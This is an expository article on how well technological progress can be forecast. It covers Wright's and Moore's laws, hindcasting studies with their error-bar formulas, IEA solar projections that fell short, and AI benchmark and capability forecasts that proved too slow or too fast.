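Individual forecasts, such as Moore's in 1965, are a poor way to judge a method because people remember them for how they turned out, while thousands of slightly wrong forecasts about ordinary products have been forgotten. It is fairer to choose a rule first and then apply it to every technology with suitable data, whatever the result.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecast with the later record. The paper repeated this for many starting years and forecast lengths.

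A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well as the winner. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. If C is cost and Q is total production, Wright's law is

C = aQ^(−w).

When production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), this becomes

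C = ae^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law. Production did grow roughly exponentially for most of the technologies, so the data could hardly separate the two formulas. They would give different forecasts if production stopped growing, because progress would then slow under Wright's law but continue unchanged under Moore's.

Forecasts were less accurate further into the future. Nagy and colleagues measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of that error rose linearly with how far ahead the forecast was made, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

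Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, used 53 technologies to work out how wide a forecast's error bars should be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data and projects it τ years ahead. This creates two kinds of error:

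1. New shocks arrive every year. Their variances add up to K²τ.
2. Past shocks distort the estimated slope, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ, so it contributes K²τ²/m.

The total variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The table gives 95% ranges for forecasts of a technology with K = 0.15, meaning that its costs typically end a year about 15% above or below the trend. Multiplying the central forecast by an entry gives the top of the range, and dividing by it gives the bottom.

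| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 20 years of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 19 | 6.4 |

The length of the record greatly affects a forecast twenty years ahead but hardly affects next year's. With five years of data, the upper end of the 20-year range is about 350 times the lower end. Someone forecasting ten years ahead from three years of AI results is in an even worse position. In this model, more than three-quarters of the variance in that forecast comes from the estimated slope.

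Even these ranges are too narrow, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond allow for this in a fuller version of the model. More importantly, the formula assumes that the underlying trend doesn't change. When growth in computation per dollar slowed after 2005, the exponential forecast for 2022 missed by a factor of about 750. With five years of data and K = 0.15, the model's 95% range would have extended only a factor of about 13 in either direction.

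The technologies in these tests are also a selected group. People collect long cost records for products that survived, and Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement. The results are therefore a better guide to how far an established trend may drift than to whether a new technology will establish one.

### Solar power

Forecasters who expect a trend to level off can also be wrong year after year. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses a well-known chart comparing actual solar installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition showed installations levelling off at about their latest value, but each time they kept growing. The 2010 edition projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, a level the world reached around the start of 2015.

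The agency described its projections as scenarios based on particular policies, not as predictions, so new subsidies could make them wrong without any mistake in the modelling. This is a better excuse for one bad edition than for a long run of them, because after several misses in the same direction the agency had good evidence that policies and costs would keep changing in solar power's favour.

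### AI forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI test scores have been wrong in similar ways. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests one to four years ahead. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the results for two of the tests as of June 2022.

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
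| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had expected models to score about 50% on MATH in 2025, but models reached that score three years early. Progress was slower than they had expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures. The direction of the error differed between the two tests, so the MATH result alone gives too simple a picture of the contest.

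In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI specialists in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

*Think Fast* (2026) measured the 50% time horizons of models that must answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, it gave a median forecast that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's new model was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

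That estimate should be treated with caution because the test was almost too easy for Astra, which answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in ten of the 37 sets. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer sets gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but this was very uncertain because there were too few long tasks. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, all counted as failures, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Adding only three such sets, with tasks lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave 43 minutes.

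When the estimate used no imaginary tasks and left out the sets that Astra had mastered, Astra's horizon was 9 minutes, still above the forecast for 2028. On the sixteen sets where a separate horizon could be estimated, however, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as the earlier GPT-5.5's overall horizon. Those sets exclude many of the tasks Astra did best, so the median probably understates its ability.

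The raw scores don't depend on these choices. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Scores rose from 28% to 92% on one set of visual puzzles and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics. Astra therefore probably beat the forecast for 2028 more than a year early, but by how much is unclear.

All these forecasts come from a period when AI improved unusually fast, and people are more likely to write about the surprises. The forecasts show that informed forecasters can greatly underestimate the pace of progress, but not that they usually do, since a sample from an earlier decade could give the opposite result.

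### AI forecasts that were too fast

According to the wiki page *Moore's Law*, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. He extrapolated the growth of computers' processing power until it matched his estimate of the human brain's, 10¹³ operations a second. Computers reached the projected power in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow.

His estimate of the brain's processing power was probably too low, which explains part of the error. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ adds 6.6 doublings, or about ten years if processing power doubles every 18 months. That moves the forecast from 2008 to 2018, when AI systems still could not write a reliable page of text. The rest of the error came from software, which improved more slowly than hardware.

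In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Image-recognition programs did improve quickly, and many hospitals now use them. But ten years later hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for unusual cases.
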